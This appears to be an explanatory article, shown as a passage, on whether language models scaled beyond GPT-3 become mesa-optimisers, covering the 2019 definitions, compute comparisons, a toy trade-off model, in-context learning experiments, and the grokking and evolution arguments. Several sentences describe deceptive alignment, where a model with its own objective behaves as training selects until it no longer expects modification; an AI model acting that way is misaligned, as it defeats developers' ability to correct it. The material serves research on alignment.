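# Whether mesa-optimisers emerge as language models are scaled up beyond GPT-3

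## What a mesa-optimiser is and what scaling past GPT-3 means

A mesa-optimiser is a trained machine-learning model that itself optimises when it runs, searching through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective it acquired in training. OpenAI released its language model GPT-3 in 2020. Since then, alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, have disagreed about whether language models become mesa-optimisers as developers make them larger, train them on more varied material and use them as agents.

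The dispute matters because developers choose the criterion used to score a model in training, but not the objective that a search inside the model would use, and the two could differ. When a model built out of fixed rules meets something unfamiliar, it will usually fail by doing something useless, whereas a model that searches could keep acting skilfully towards the wrong objective. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) coined the term "mesa-optimiser" in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, taking "mesa" as the Greek opposite of "meta". They were certain that the systems of their day did not produce dangerous mesa-optimisers, but said that nobody knew whether later systems would.

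### How training produces a language model

Training a neural network means adjusting a large set of numbers, called its parameters or weights, to make a cost function, or loss, as small as possible (Hanada 2026, *Deep Learning for Physicists*). The usual method is gradient descent. The training program runs the network on a batch of examples, measures the loss, calculates which direction to change each weight to lower the loss, moves every weight a small step in that direction, and repeats. Each update is written θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where θ stands for the weights, L for the loss and η for the step size. Because the loss depends on the network's outputs, two networks that give identical outputs on the training data get the same loss, even if they compute those outputs differently.

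For a language model, the examples are stretches of text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, averaged over the text. If the model gave that token a probability of one quarter, the loss at that position is ln 4, or about 1.39. Researchers often report the loss as perplexity, which is e raised to the loss, or 4 in this example.

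Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers. In every layer, attention lets each position draw on earlier positions, and further arithmetic then transforms the result. The last layer produces the probabilities for the next token. One run from input to output is a forward pass, and the intermediate numbers are the network's activations. GPT-3 has 96 layers and can take in 2,048 tokens at once. It writes text by running one forward pass per token and adding each new token to its input. A search could therefore take place in the activations of a single pass, or across many passes in a chain of thought, which is intermediate reasoning that the model writes out before it answers. The 2019 definition of a mesa-optimiser predates models that reason at length in writing, and it leaves unclear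 whether a search conducted in text counts as internal.

Most developers now add a second stage of training, reinforcement learning. The model produces a whole answer or a series of actions, a grader scores the result, and the training program changes the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, says this stage teaches Anthropic's models to solve science problems and write code, among many other things. The original GPT-3 had no such stage and was trained only to predict the next token.

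### The 2019 definition

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through a space of possibilities for those that score high on an objective function, and if it represents that objective explicitly. The possibilities may be outputs, plans, policies or strategies. This definition depends on the system's internal structure, so good results don't prove that a system is an optimiser. A bottle cap, their example, keeps water in the bottle very reliably but doesn't search for anything. Its designer did, among possible tools for the job. Similarly, training optimises an ordinary image classifier to make few errors, but the classifier need not optimise anything itself. It can use learned heuristics, which are rules fixed during training that give good outputs without comparing alternatives.

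Gradient descent is an optimiser by this definition, since it searches through possible weights. In the paper's vocabulary it is the base optimiser, and the loss or reward by which it judges the model is the base objective. If the model that comes out of training also searches, then the model is a mesa-optimiser, and the objective its own search uses is the mesa-objective. The term covers the network as a whole; the idea does not require a small agent lodged somewhere inside it. Inner alignment is agreement between the mesa-objective and the base objective. (Whether the base objective captures what the programmers wanted in the first place is a separate problem, outer alignment.)

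A maze example shows how the two objectives can differ. Suppose a developer trains an agent by reinforcement learning, giving a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, and every door in the training mazes happens to be red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" then earn the same reward throughout training. In new mazes with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the agent may go to a blue door, or it may navigate just as skilfully to a red object. "Risks from Learned Optimization" treats deceptive alignment as the most worrying case, in which a mesa-optimiser with its own objective represents what training selects for and behaves accordingly until it no longer expects to be modified.

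The agent that heads for red objects need not be a mesa-optimiser, though, because a heuristic such as "turn towards red" might produce the same behaviour. Daniel Filan, who hosts the podcast AXRP, suggested to Hubinger that a behavioural definition might be easier to reason with, since gradient descent selects mainly on behaviour and researchers can say little about the insides of networks. Hubinger answered that behaviour in training cannot distinguish a model with an internal objective from a bundle of heuristics that gives the same results, yet the two may act very differently in new situations. The inductive bias of the training process, its tendency to arrive at some kinds of solution and not others, determines which of the two emerges. Estimating how often that bias leads to optimisers requires a definition of what an optimiser looks like on the inside.

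That seems right, but the structural definition is hard to apply to neural networks. In a planning program written by hand, the candidate plans and the scoring function have names in the code. In a neural network they would be patterns spread over thousands of activations, and someone has to judge how explicit a representation must be and how many alternatives the network must consider for the process to count as search. Hubinger and colleagues conceded that the field had no formal specification of optimisation. Some of the disagreement since then has been about where to draw these lines, and experiments can't settle that.

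The same paper distinguishes the mesa-objective from the behavioural objective, which is the objective an observer would infer from watching the system act. An observer could assign a behavioural objective to any object, even a bottle cap, by saying that its goal is to behave as it does. The inferred objective is informative only if it is simple and predicts what the system will do in untested situations.

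### Three claims under one name

Researchers have used "mesa-optimiser" for claims of very different strength:

- (a) the model runs an optimisation step on the data in its prompt;
- (b) the model searches over future outputs or actions before choosing the present one;
- (c) the model's search serves a persistent objective, one that guides its choices across many different tasks and prompts.

Claim (a) grew out of GPT-3's best-known ability. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) gave the model a prompt containing typically 10 to 100 worked examples of a task, such as English sentences with their French translations, followed by a new item to complete. GPT-3 often performed the task without any change to its weights. The researchers named this in-context learning and described it as an "inner loop" that runs within the forward pass, with pretraining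 as the outer loop. They left open whether the model learns a new task from the prompt or recognises one from its training. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay written soon after GPT-3 appeared, claimed more boldly that training on sufficiently varied text had produced a model that had "learned to learn".

A prompt might contain the pairs 1 and 3, 2 and 5, and 3 and 7, followed by a 4. A model might answer 9 by carrying out, in its layers, something equivalent to fitting a straight line by reducing the squared error. That would count as optimisation, with the error of the fit as its objective. But the objective would last only as long as the prompt and would concern nothing outside it.

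Claim (b) is closer to the 2019 paper, which describes a network that predicts the outcomes of several plans and looks for one that leads to a desired result. The paper gives the example of TreeQN, a game-playing agent with a tree search built in by its designers, and suggests that a sufficiently flexible network could learn a similar procedure without anyone building it in. A language model would do the equivalent if it compared several ways a sentence could end and picked the next word to suit the best one. A weaker possibility is that the model might represent a single future word and choose the present word to lead up to it, without comparing that future word with any other. This would be internal planning, because a representation of the future shapes the present output, but it would not be search.

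Most of the concern about safety rests on claim (c). A model could search for a rhyme in response to one prompt and a software bug in response to the next, taking its objective from each prompt, and have no goal that outlasts either. In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues say they assume that search gives a system enough structure to expect coherent objectives. They think this assumption is reasonable, but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for them. Deceptive alignment also requires an objective that extends across updates to the model's weights.

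Demonstrating (a) therefore does not partly demonstrate (c). A model that fits lines to numbers in its prompt may have no tendency to plan, and a model that plans a few words ahead may have no lasting aim. Later sections assess the evidence for each claim separately.

### What GPT-3 scale means

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier non-sparse language model, and OpenAI trained it on about 300 billion tokens. "Larger than GPT-3" may mean that a model has more parameters, was trained on more text, or used more computation in training. These measures used to rise roughly together, but they no longer do.

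A simple formula connects them. A forward pass costs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards through the network to find how each weight should change costs about twice as much as the forward pass. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) therefore puts training at about six operations per parameter per token, or C ≈ 6ND, with N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The formula omits the extra work of attending to earlier text. For GPT-3, with its short context, that work adds only about 1.4 per cent to a forward pass. Putting in the numbers gives

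6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) ≈ 3.15 × 10²³ operations,

and the appendix of Brown and colleagues lists 3.14 × 10²³.

The Qwen group at the Chinese company Alibaba reports in *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) that it trained every Qwen3 model on 36 trillion tokens, 120 times as many as GPT-3 saw. The 14-billion-parameter model is dense, meaning that it uses all its parameters for every token, so its pretraining took about 6 × (1.4 × 10¹⁰) × (3.6 × 10¹³), or 3.0 × 10²⁴ operations. That is nearly ten times GPT-3's compute, for a model with less than a tenth of its parameters. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a study of training data, applies the same formula to still smaller Qwen3 models, and even the one with 1.7 billion parameters used slightly more compute than GPT-3 by this estimate.

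| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Layers | Compute (operations) | Multiple of GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 96 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.7 billion | 36 trillion | 28 | 3.7 × 10²³ | 1.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 36 trillion | 36 | 8.6 × 10²³ | 2.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 14 billion | 36 trillion | 40 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 10 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 235 billion (22 billion active) | 36 trillion | 94 | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 15 |

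The last row lists a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parameters. It has more parameters in total than GPT-3, but its compute depends on the 22 billion that are active for each token, about an eighth of GPT-3's count.

The column of layers matters for mesa-optimisation because layers run one after another, so their number limits how many sequential steps a network can take in one forward pass. Qwen3-14B was trained with ten times GPT-3's compute but has fewer than half its layers. If internal search needs a long chain of steps, Qwen3-14B has less room for it in a single pass. But it is far ahead of GPT-3 if the amount of varied text used in training matters more. Whether a result from a 14-billion-parameter model counts as evidence from beyond GPT-3 may therefore depend on which argument is being tested.

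Compute is also an imperfect summary. The Qwen group found that its Qwen3 base models performed about as well as larger models from the previous generation. For example, the 14-billion-parameter model matched a 32-billion-parameter predecessor. The group also trained its smaller models partly on the outputs of its larger ones, and the formula does not include the larger models' training in the smaller models' compute. Reinforcement learning requires a separate calculation. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts ten operations per parameter for every token a model generates in that stage: two to generate the token, two for a frozen reference model to evaluate it, and six to update the weights.

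The multiples are much bigger at the frontier. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest run it knew of at the time of its estimate, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, some 1,600 times GPT-3's total. Yet the most capable models are not always the ones trained with the most compute. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year each took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, often far less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. The forum user backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, relays a clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning. A model just under that limit would still have used about 320 times GPT-3's compute, and the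 biggest models may have exceeded it, since McCandlish said only "most".

Instead of counting operations, one could compare models by their pretraining loss, which measures how well they predict text. Kaplan calls this loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but points out that it does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. Two models with equal loss may therefore have had very different amounts of reinforcement learning. GPT-3 had none, so a current assistant differs from it in both size and kind of training, and we cannot tell from a difference in behaviour alone which of the two was responsible.

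### What probes and patching can show

If being a mesa-optimiser is a matter of structure, researchers have to look inside the network. Much of the evidence comes from two techniques.

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to read information from a network's activations. To probe the maze agent, researchers run it through a few thousand mazes, record the activations at one layer, and label each maze by whether the nearest red object is to the left or right. They then fit a weighted sum of the activations to predict the label, and test it on mazes they held back. High accuracy means that the layer carries the information in a form a weighted sum can recover.

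A probe's success does not mean that the agent uses the information. The position of the red object might be a by-product of recognising doors, and no later layer might draw on it. The picture of the maze already contains the position, so a sensible control is to fit the same probe to a network with random weights. If that works nearly as well, the probe's success reflects the mazes rather than anything the agent learned. The same problem is more acute in language models. A probe may predict, from the activations at one word, which word will come five places later. The model might be planning that word, but the probe could also succeed without any planning if the text so far makes the word likely.

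Activation patching tests whether particular activations affect a network's behaviour by replacing them with activations recorded on another input. Researchers run the agent in a maze with the red object on the left, then in an otherwise identical maze with the object on the right. They then rerun the first maze, overwriting a chosen set of activations with the values from the second. If the agent now turns right, those activations influence which way it goes. The set has to be small, because overwriting an entire layer wouldn't show which activations in it matter. If the behaviour doesn't change, the result is harder to interpret, since the network may carry the same information by another route. Patching can also put the network in a state that no real maze would produce, so an odd result may come from the intervention rather than from how the agent normally works.

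Even a clean patching result does not show that the agent is searching, because an agent with the heuristic "turn towards red" would respond to the patch in the same way as a planner. To support claim (b), researchers would have to find representations of several candidate routes and something that scores them, then show that changing one route's score changes which route the agent takes. To support claim (c), they would have to find the same scoring used in tasks unrelated to mazes.

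## The case that larger and broader training produces internal optimisers

Training can make a model good at its tasks by giving it either many heuristics or a procedure for working out answers when it runs. Hubinger and colleagues argued in 2019 that the procedure becomes the better option as the tasks become more varied. They were thinking mainly of reinforcement learning and offered no experiments. Later versions of the argument, including those about language models, mostly follow the same reasoning.

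### Why training might favour search

Some tasks don't require search. A short list of rules is enough to play noughts and crosses perfectly, so a model that only has to play that game gains nothing by comparing moves. Chess has far too many positions for such a list to work. In 2019 the best algorithms for chess, Go and shogi used a hand-written tree search guided by learned heuristics. Hubinger and colleagues thought that an ordinary network with no built-in search would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search to play chess well, and researchers have since looked for this kind of search inside chess networks.

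Gradient descent has to fix a heuristic in advance that works in every situation the model meets, whereas a search only has to find a good action for the current one. When nearly every situation is new, a model that searches can adapt immediately, while a model built from heuristics repeats its mistakes until further training changes it.

Search can also be a compact way to store complicated behaviour. A general path-finding algorithm takes up less space than a list of every turn in a long maze, and it works in any maze. If training favours short descriptions strongly enough, it might produce a path-finder even when the training data contain only one maze. So compression could favour search in a narrow environment as well as a broad one, as long as the task has structure to exploit, which classifying random noise does not.

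Training data that records human behaviour is another reason to expect internal optimisers. People compare options and pursue goals, so a model that predicts them may need to represent how they choose, and could reuse that representation to make choices of its own. Hubinger and colleagues applied this argument to any training data that humans generate, even when the task never mentions people. This is probably the part of the case that bears most directly on language models, but it is also the least developed, since a model could represent that a chess player wants to win without using that representation to select its own outputs.

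A larger network can represent more algorithms, including searches. A lookup table that stores each answer separately will never be an optimiser, however long it trains. Training also tends towards simple solutions, partly because developers often add a penalty for complexity and partly because neural networks seem to fit simple functions more readily than complicated ones. Extra capacity makes room for a search, but it also makes room for more memorised answers, which reduces the need for a compact solution. The 2019 argument doesn't establish which effect is stronger.

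*Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) restates the case as three pressures (compression, varied environments and tasks that need planning) and concludes that mesa-optimisation is likely in capable systems. It adds that, in varied environments, encoding behaviour directly would take exponentially more parameters than encoding a search procedure. Hubinger and colleagues were more cautious, describing a pressure towards mesa-optimisation but also several factors that work against it.

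### What works against it

Gradient descent improves a network in small steps, which may not lead to a model that searches. To choose a move by searching, a model needs to propose candidates, predict where each leads and score the results. If a model with only some of these parts does no better than one with none, gradient descent does not favour building them. Training might then never find a mesa-optimiser, even if one were the best possible solution. This obstacle is less serious if training easily escapes from solutions that are only locally good.

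Search also takes time. Hubinger and colleagues expected that penalising long model descriptions would favour mesa-optimisers and that penalising long running times would disfavour them, because a model with little time does better with results worked out beforehand. A transformer's fixed number of layers limits its running time in this way, though models that reason in writing can loosen the limit by saving intermediate results. Hubinger and colleagues also offered a speculative conjecture that neither the smallest nor the shallowest circuit that solves a problem can be a mesa-optimiser. Other researchers later proposed counterexamples.

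Finally, developers use vastly more computation to train a model than to run it once, so it often makes sense for the base optimiser to find good heuristics during training, which the model can then apply without running its own search. Hubinger and colleagues thought this was true of many models of their time. For GPT-3, one forward pass takes about 3.5 × 10¹¹ operations per token, and training took about 900 billion times as many. By the formula C ≈ 6ND, this ratio is three times the number of training tokens, so training on more text increases it. This consideration alone suggests that a model trained for longer should rely more on heuristics, unless it also does more computation for each answer.

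Developers can also deliberately make internal optimisers less likely to emerge. Hubinger and colleagues suggested that building search into a system leaves less for a learned search to contribute, and that many systems, each restricted to its own task, would need to search less than one general system.

### A toy model of the trade-off

Hubinger and colleagues put the main part of their argument into a small model. An environment contains N types of task, each of which needs its own separate policy. Training supplies a fixed amount of effort, P, in bits, where one bit is enough to halve the set of candidate solutions. The trained model can do x bits of optimisation itself when it runs, but building a model capable of that uses up f(x) bits of the training effort. Whatever is left over, P − f(x), goes into tuning heuristics, and the base optimiser has to divide it among all N types. Run-time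 optimisation needs no such division, since the model can direct all of it at the task in hand. Each task therefore gets (P − f(x))/N bits from tuning and x bits from the model's own work, and the base optimiser chooses x to make the total as large as possible:

x* = argmax over x of [(P − f(x))/N + x], with f(x) ≤ P.

To find the best x, consider adding a little more run-time optimisation. One extra bit adds 1 to the total and takes away f′(x)/N, the tuning each task loses. Adding more is worthwhile until the loss equals the gain, which happens when

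f′(x*) = N.

This is a maximum if each extra bit of search costs more to build than the one before.

The 2019 paper leaves f unspecified and gives no numbers, so the following example is an added illustration. If f(x) = x², then f′(x) = 2x and x* = N/2, as long as the training budget is large enough to reach that value.

| Training effort P | Task types N | Run-time optimisation x* | Tuning per task | Total per task |
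|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 5 | 997.5 | 1,002.5 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 50 | 75 | 125 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 50 | 9,975 | 10,025 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 (at the limit) | 0 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 750 | 1,250 |

In this model, task diversity drives mesa-optimisation, but more training alone does not. With 10 types of task, run-time optimisation contributes 5 bits out of 1,002.5, or half of one per cent. With 100 types, it contributes 50 out of 125, or 40 per cent. Multiplying the training effort by a hundred while keeping 100 types leaves x* at 50, because P doesn't appear in the condition f′(x*) = N. All the extra effort goes into heuristics, and the share of run-time optimisation falls back to half of one per cent.

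The exception comes from the limit f(x) ≤ P. With 1,000 types of task, the best value of x would be 500, which takes 250,000 bits to build, but a budget of 10,000 allows only x = 100. Raising the budget to a million then increases the amount of search from 100 to 500. For this choice of f, the limit applies whenever N is greater than 2√P, so scale matters only when the number of task types is large enough relative to the training budget. That might well be the case for text from the whole internet, but nobody knows how to count the types of task it contains.

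### How far the assumptions hold

The model assumes that tuning for one type of task does nothing for any other, but in language, grammar, arithmetic and general knowledge help with many tasks at once. If every bit of tuning helped ten types of task, the 100 types would behave like 10, and x* would drop from 50 to 5. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledged that N is vague, because one can divide the same environment into instances at different levels of detail. If the same heuristics work for new subjects, doubling the number of subjects in a corpus might barely increase the effective N.

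The model also assumes that f, the optimisation power needed to build a search, does not depend on N, the number of tasks. Hubinger and colleagues defended this by arguing that optimisation is a general algorithm that looks much the same everywhere, though they conceded that the independence would not be complete. The procedure for comparing options might carry over from chess to writing an essay, but predicting the consequences of a move takes different knowledge from predicting those of a sentence. Diversity favours search only to the extent that f grows more slowly than the number of tasks. If f grows in proportion to the number of tasks, diversity stops mattering. With f(x) = Nx²/10, for example, x* is 5 for every N, provided there is enough optimisation power to build the search.

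Experiments with small transformers give some evidence on these points. They compare memorising the training tasks with learning a general procedure. This differs somewhat from comparing heuristics with search, because a general procedure need not involve search. But the trade-off is similar, and the researchers could control the diversity of the training tasks exactly.

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) trained models on sequences of up to 16 input-output pairs. A hidden linear rule in eight dimensions, plus some noise, produced the outputs in each sequence, and the model had to predict each output from the pairs before it. The study varied the number of rules used in training and tested the models on new ones. Models trained on few rules behaved as though those were the only possible rules.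 The behaviour changed at a threshold between roughly 16,000 and 33,000 rules (2¹⁴ to 2¹⁵). With more training sequences per rule, models below the threshold came closer to pure memorisation, while models above it came closer to ridge regression, a standard fitting method that works for any such rule, even though memorising would have given a lower training loss.

That agrees with the toy model on the most relevant point, which is that additional training did not make up for a lack of diversity and did harm below the threshold. The result also seems fairly robust. In *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025), a threshold in task diversity remained when the training tasks had some structure instead of varying equally in all directions, and did not depend on which tasks the researchers used for testing.

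*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) also gives some support to the assumption about f. It studies two-layer transformers trained on sequences from a set of Markov chains, which are random processes whose next state depends only on the current one. The general solution is to count how often each state has followed the current one so far in the sequence. Once the number of chains passed a threshold, the training time needed for this solution to appear did not depend on their number. But every chain had the same form, so one counting procedure works for all of them. The tasks in text have much less in common, so f could still rise with N when models are trained on text.

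The results on model size are less favourable to the idea that scale produces general procedures. Raventós and colleagues found that adding layers or width to a small transformer raised the threshold, so that it needed more varied data before it stopped memorising. In their larger model, extra width made no difference. A penalty on large weights lowered the threshold. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, accounted for such results in three kinds of task with a formula that has only three fitted parameters. It weighs two terms:

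log-odds of memorising = (advantage of memorising in training loss, which counts for more as training goes on) − (penalty for the extra complexity of memorising).

Early in training the penalty outweighs the lower loss of memorising, and the model uses the simpler general strategy. With moderate diversity, the lower loss eventually outweighs the penalty, and the model switches to memorising. More tasks make memorising more complex, which delays the switch. Wurgaft and colleagues also found that widening part of the network weakened the penalty, which suggests that larger models memorise more because complexity is penalised less in them. So if large language models do use general procedures rather than memorising, the variety of the data is a more likely cause than the number of parameters.

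Researchers disagree about whether models keep the general solution as training continues. Wurgaft and colleagues observed a slow drift towards memorising even with very varied tasks, whereas Raventós and colleagues had reported movement only towards the general solution. By Wurgaft and colleagues' formula, the time before a model switches to memorising grows faster than task diversity, so in practice training might never last long enough for the switch. Gibson and colleagues found evidence for a second, higher threshold of task diversity, above which models keep the general solution indefinitely.

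The toy model assumes that the base optimiser picks the best division of effort, but the outcome may instead depend on which mechanism forms first. In *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, Nguyen and Reddy (2024) found that the transition in their small transformer depended on the relative speeds at which its memorising and generalising parts learned, not on limits to its capacity. Gibson and colleagues likewise attributed their lower threshold to a race between circuits. If training generally works this way, reachability deserves more weight than the toy model gives it, because training can settle on heuristics that form sooner even when search would eventually perform better.

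### The argument applied to GPT-3

In online discussion after GPT-3's release in 2020, Hubinger said that the task of language modelling meets all the conditions for producing mesa-optimisers. Part of the reasoning was that gradient descent changes the weights only after the model has made its prediction, so the model itself has to work out anything about the particular prompt that a good prediction depends on. Hubinger's example was that predicting what a person will say next requires learning from the prompt what that person is trying to do.

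Text seems to fit the 2019 conditions well, since it covers a huge range of subjects and humans wrote most of it. Hanada, in 2026, still includes next-word prediction among the tasks for which gradient descent can produce a mesa-optimiser. But Hubinger's example doesn't show that the model's computation compares alternatives. Every useful heuristic responds to its input, so the need to work something out from the prompt shows only that the model must compute a good deal when it runs.

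John Maxwell argued more specifically in 2020 that a language model could lower its prediction loss by looking ahead. His argument starts from beam search, a method of generating text that keeps a small number of partial continuations, extends each by one word in several ways, discards all but the most probable, and repeats. It can avoid a word that looks likely now but leaves only unlikely continuations. In Maxwell's example, a model is continuing a rhyming poem about cheeses. "Orange" seems the most likely next word, but it is hard to rhyme, while "marigold" can be continued in many ways. A model that combined its first guess with the results of a beam search would give "marigold" a higher probability. If that is the word in the training text, gradient descent will move the weights towards whatever internal structure makes such predictions.

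In a hypothetical case, looking ahead raises the probability of the correct word from 10 to 40 per cent, which lowers the loss at that word by ln 4, or about 1.39. If the model meets one such word in every thousand, its average loss falls by about 0.0014. Gradient descent accumulates small gains like this, so there would still be an incentive to look ahead as long as doing so did not use up capacity that could reduce the loss more elsewhere.

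Maxwell did not know how often such cases occur, and a main point of dispute became whether ordinary prose contains enough of them. Maxwell also acknowledged that a model might find it easier to learn which words are hard to rhyme. A heuristic against ending lines with "orange" would bring most of the same gain without any search. Maxwell thought beam search was unusually well suited to running inside a transformer, because it needs fewer sequential steps than most optimisation algorithms, but the number of layers would still limit how far ahead the model could look.

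Maxwell proposed testing whether GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, would assign a higher probability to real text when combined with an external beam search. GPT-2 was the safer choice because GPT-3 might already look ahead internally. A positive result would show that there is an incentive for models to learn to look ahead, but a negative one would be harder to interpret, since the external search would also add nothing if the model had already learned to search internally.

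Maxwell worried that a model might use its lookahead for other purposes. Training text contains chess problems in which Black must win in six moves against the best play. To predict a solution, a model that could look ahead might actually plan, by searching for continuations of the game that meet this condition. The compression argument gives some support to such reuse, because one search routine takes fewer weights than a separate routine for every subject. If Maxwell's argument is right, it supports claim (b), search over future outputs. It does not establish claim (c), a persistent objective, because a shared routine need not serve one. That would take a further step, which neither diversity nor compression obviously supplies.

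### Whether an optimiser could appear suddenly

In the worked example, the amount of search rises smoothly with diversity. It would jump if a search needed a minimum amount of machinery to do anything useful. For example, this machinery might take 2,500 bits, so that f(x) = 2,500 + x² for any x above zero. With P still at 10,000, building a search is then worthwhile only when there are more than 100 types of task, and at that point the best x jumps from 0 to about 50. This calculation doesn't show whether gradient descent would find the best x.

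*Mesa-Optimizers via Grokking*, a forum post, uses experiments with small networks to suggest how training might produce internal optimisers. Grokking is a delayed jump in a network's ability to generalise. In January 2022 a team at OpenAI reported training networks on problems such as modular division, which uses arithmetic that wraps around like a clock. The networks soon solved the training problems almost perfectly but did badly on new ones. After a long further period of training with no apparent change, they began to solve the new problems too. Neel Nanda and Tom Lieberum later analysed networks of this kind and found that they had learned an algorithm based on the discrete Fourier transform. Their explanation was that a network can memorise through small, separate changes, whereas the general algorithm needs several parts to work together. Once further memorising brings little benefit,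 a mild penalty on complexity favours the general circuit, which then takes over quickly.

*Mesa-Optimizers via Grokking* applies this to an agent that has memorised a complicated policy. Suppose that a simple optimiser circuit forms and gives the right action in some situations. Training can lower the network's complexity by letting the circuit handle those situations if

complexity of the memorised policy there > complexity of the optimiser + complexity of specifying when to use it.

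An optimiser that can handle more situations meets this condition more easily, so it could spread through the network once it was established in a small part. The post adds that large models might go through many such changes at once, making the overall loss curve look smooth. Developers watching the loss would then see no sign of the change.

The first commenter on the post objected that grokking doesn't provide a mechanism, because the experiments that produce it differ substantially from the training of language models. In the commenter's view, grokking hints at something more basic, which is that simple, general solutions often exist but need many components to line up, and training favours them once there is enough data. This reading seems more defensible, because the post's story begins with an agent that has memorised a nearly complete policy, which is a strange starting point for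 a language model that sees an enormous variety of text.

However, networks can change suddenly without memorising first. In the experiments of Gibson and colleagues, networks trained on many Markov chains began by predicting each state from its overall frequency. They then switched abruptly, without first memorising the chains, to counting which states had followed the current one. This makes it credible that a general circuit could appear suddenly in a language model. But this counting takes two attention layers working together, and a planner would presumably need more parts, so the experiments do not show whether gradient descent can assemble one.

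### The evolution analogy

The best-known argument for mesa-optimisation is that evolution seems to have produced it once already. Natural selection favours organisms that pass on their genes. It gave plants fixed responses, or heuristics, but it gave humans brains that set goals other than spreading genes and plan how to reach them. Hubinger and colleagues treat evolution as the base optimiser, genetic fitness as the base objective and the human brain as the mesa-optimiser. They point out that people can do very badly by the standard of fitness, for example when they decide not to have children. Hanada adds the example of the taste for sweet food, which helped our ancestors find scarce nutrition and now makes people overweight. *Deceptively Aligned Mesa-Optimizers*, an essay for general readers, adds that intelligence does not correct the mismatch, since a person can understand that the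 sex drive exists because it led to reproduction and still use contraception.

Hubinger and colleagues also used evolution to illustrate the effect of diversity. Natural selection is spread over a very wide range of circumstances, so the policies it tunes directly, such as those of plants, have to be simple. Animals with nervous systems can respond to their immediate circumstances, and humans can find good policies in environments their ancestors never encountered.

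The main objection to the analogy with evolution is that natural selection shapes brains only indirectly, by acting on the DNA that specifies them. Hubinger and colleagues call this an information funnel. It creates pressure to compress, because a genome that cannot spell out every response might do better to specify a brain that works responses out. They also note that gradient descent has no such funnel, since it sets each weight directly. The analogy would fit better if developers used an automatic search to design the learning system, and that system then had to learn many different tasks. One critic also argued that genes can specify a loop once and reuse it, whereas a network would have to learn each step of an optimisation separately in every layer. The critic withdrew this argument after reading evidence that transformers can learn something like gradient descent in their layers.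 The lack of a funnel still removes one reason to expect gradient descent to produce optimisers as evolution did.

Hubinger and colleagues offered the comparison with evolution as an evocative analogy and, to some extent, an existence proof, but did not expect it to survive intense scrutiny. It shows that local improvement without foresight can produce an optimiser whose objective differs from the criterion that shaped it, but not how often this happens. Evolution produced many species that rely on heuristics and very few that plan as humans do, so even if the analogy holds, it doesn't imply that mesa-optimisers are the usual result.

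## The case that predicting text does not require internal search

In 2020, Maxwell claimed that a language model could lower its loss by looking ahead, and critics objected immediately. They accepted that a transformer might look ahead a little, but doubted that this would lower the loss on ordinary text enough for training to build a search. According to a separate argument from 2022, a text predictor can write like someone with goals without having any. Both the objections and the 2022 argument concern models trained only to predict the next token.

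### Text and weather

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist compared predicting text to predicting the weather. Weather is chaotic, so even the best possible forecast quickly gets worse as it reaches further ahead. Text becomes unpredictable for other reasons. People write to tell readers something they could not have worked out from the earlier text. The model also has only the text, so even if it could predict exactly what any given person would say next, it couldn't be sure who was writing or for whom.

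On this view, a language model guesses what one particular author wrote next, which has little in common with a chess player's search for the best move. After a few words, the model's guesses will almost certainly differ from what the author wrote. "Orange" might even be a good guess in Maxwell's poem about cheeses, because an author who wanted to show how hard the word is to rhyme would choose it.

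The exact wording of a text quickly becomes unpredictable. As a rough estimate, if a model typically gives the correct token a probability of one quarter, it gives the correct next five tokens a probability of (1/4)⁵, or about one in a thousand, and the correct next ten about one in a million. A beam search that keeps a handful of continuations that long will hardly ever include the real one.

Maxwell replied that lookahead doesn't have to be accurate, as long as it improves the probabilities for the next word. This is a good reply because the next word usually depends on some general property of the text to come rather than its exact wording. A model may be unable to predict how a verse will end and still assign a fairly high probability to it rhyming. Maxwell also thought nostalgebraist had overstated the problem of authorship. Even though a byline can be false, it makes one author far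 more likely than others, and a model could use that information as a human reader would.

The comparison with weather also fits some kinds of text badly. A chess position nearly determines the solution to the problem, and the first step out of a maze depends on the whole route. Nostalgebraist's argument depends on such text being rare, which nobody in the discussion measured. Some commenters who had used beam search to generate text reported that it helped with translation, where there is roughly a right answer, but made long, open-ended text repetitive. This is some support for nostalgebraist, but only indirect, because a method can produce dull text and still improve predictions of the next word.

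### What an ideal predictor gains from looking ahead

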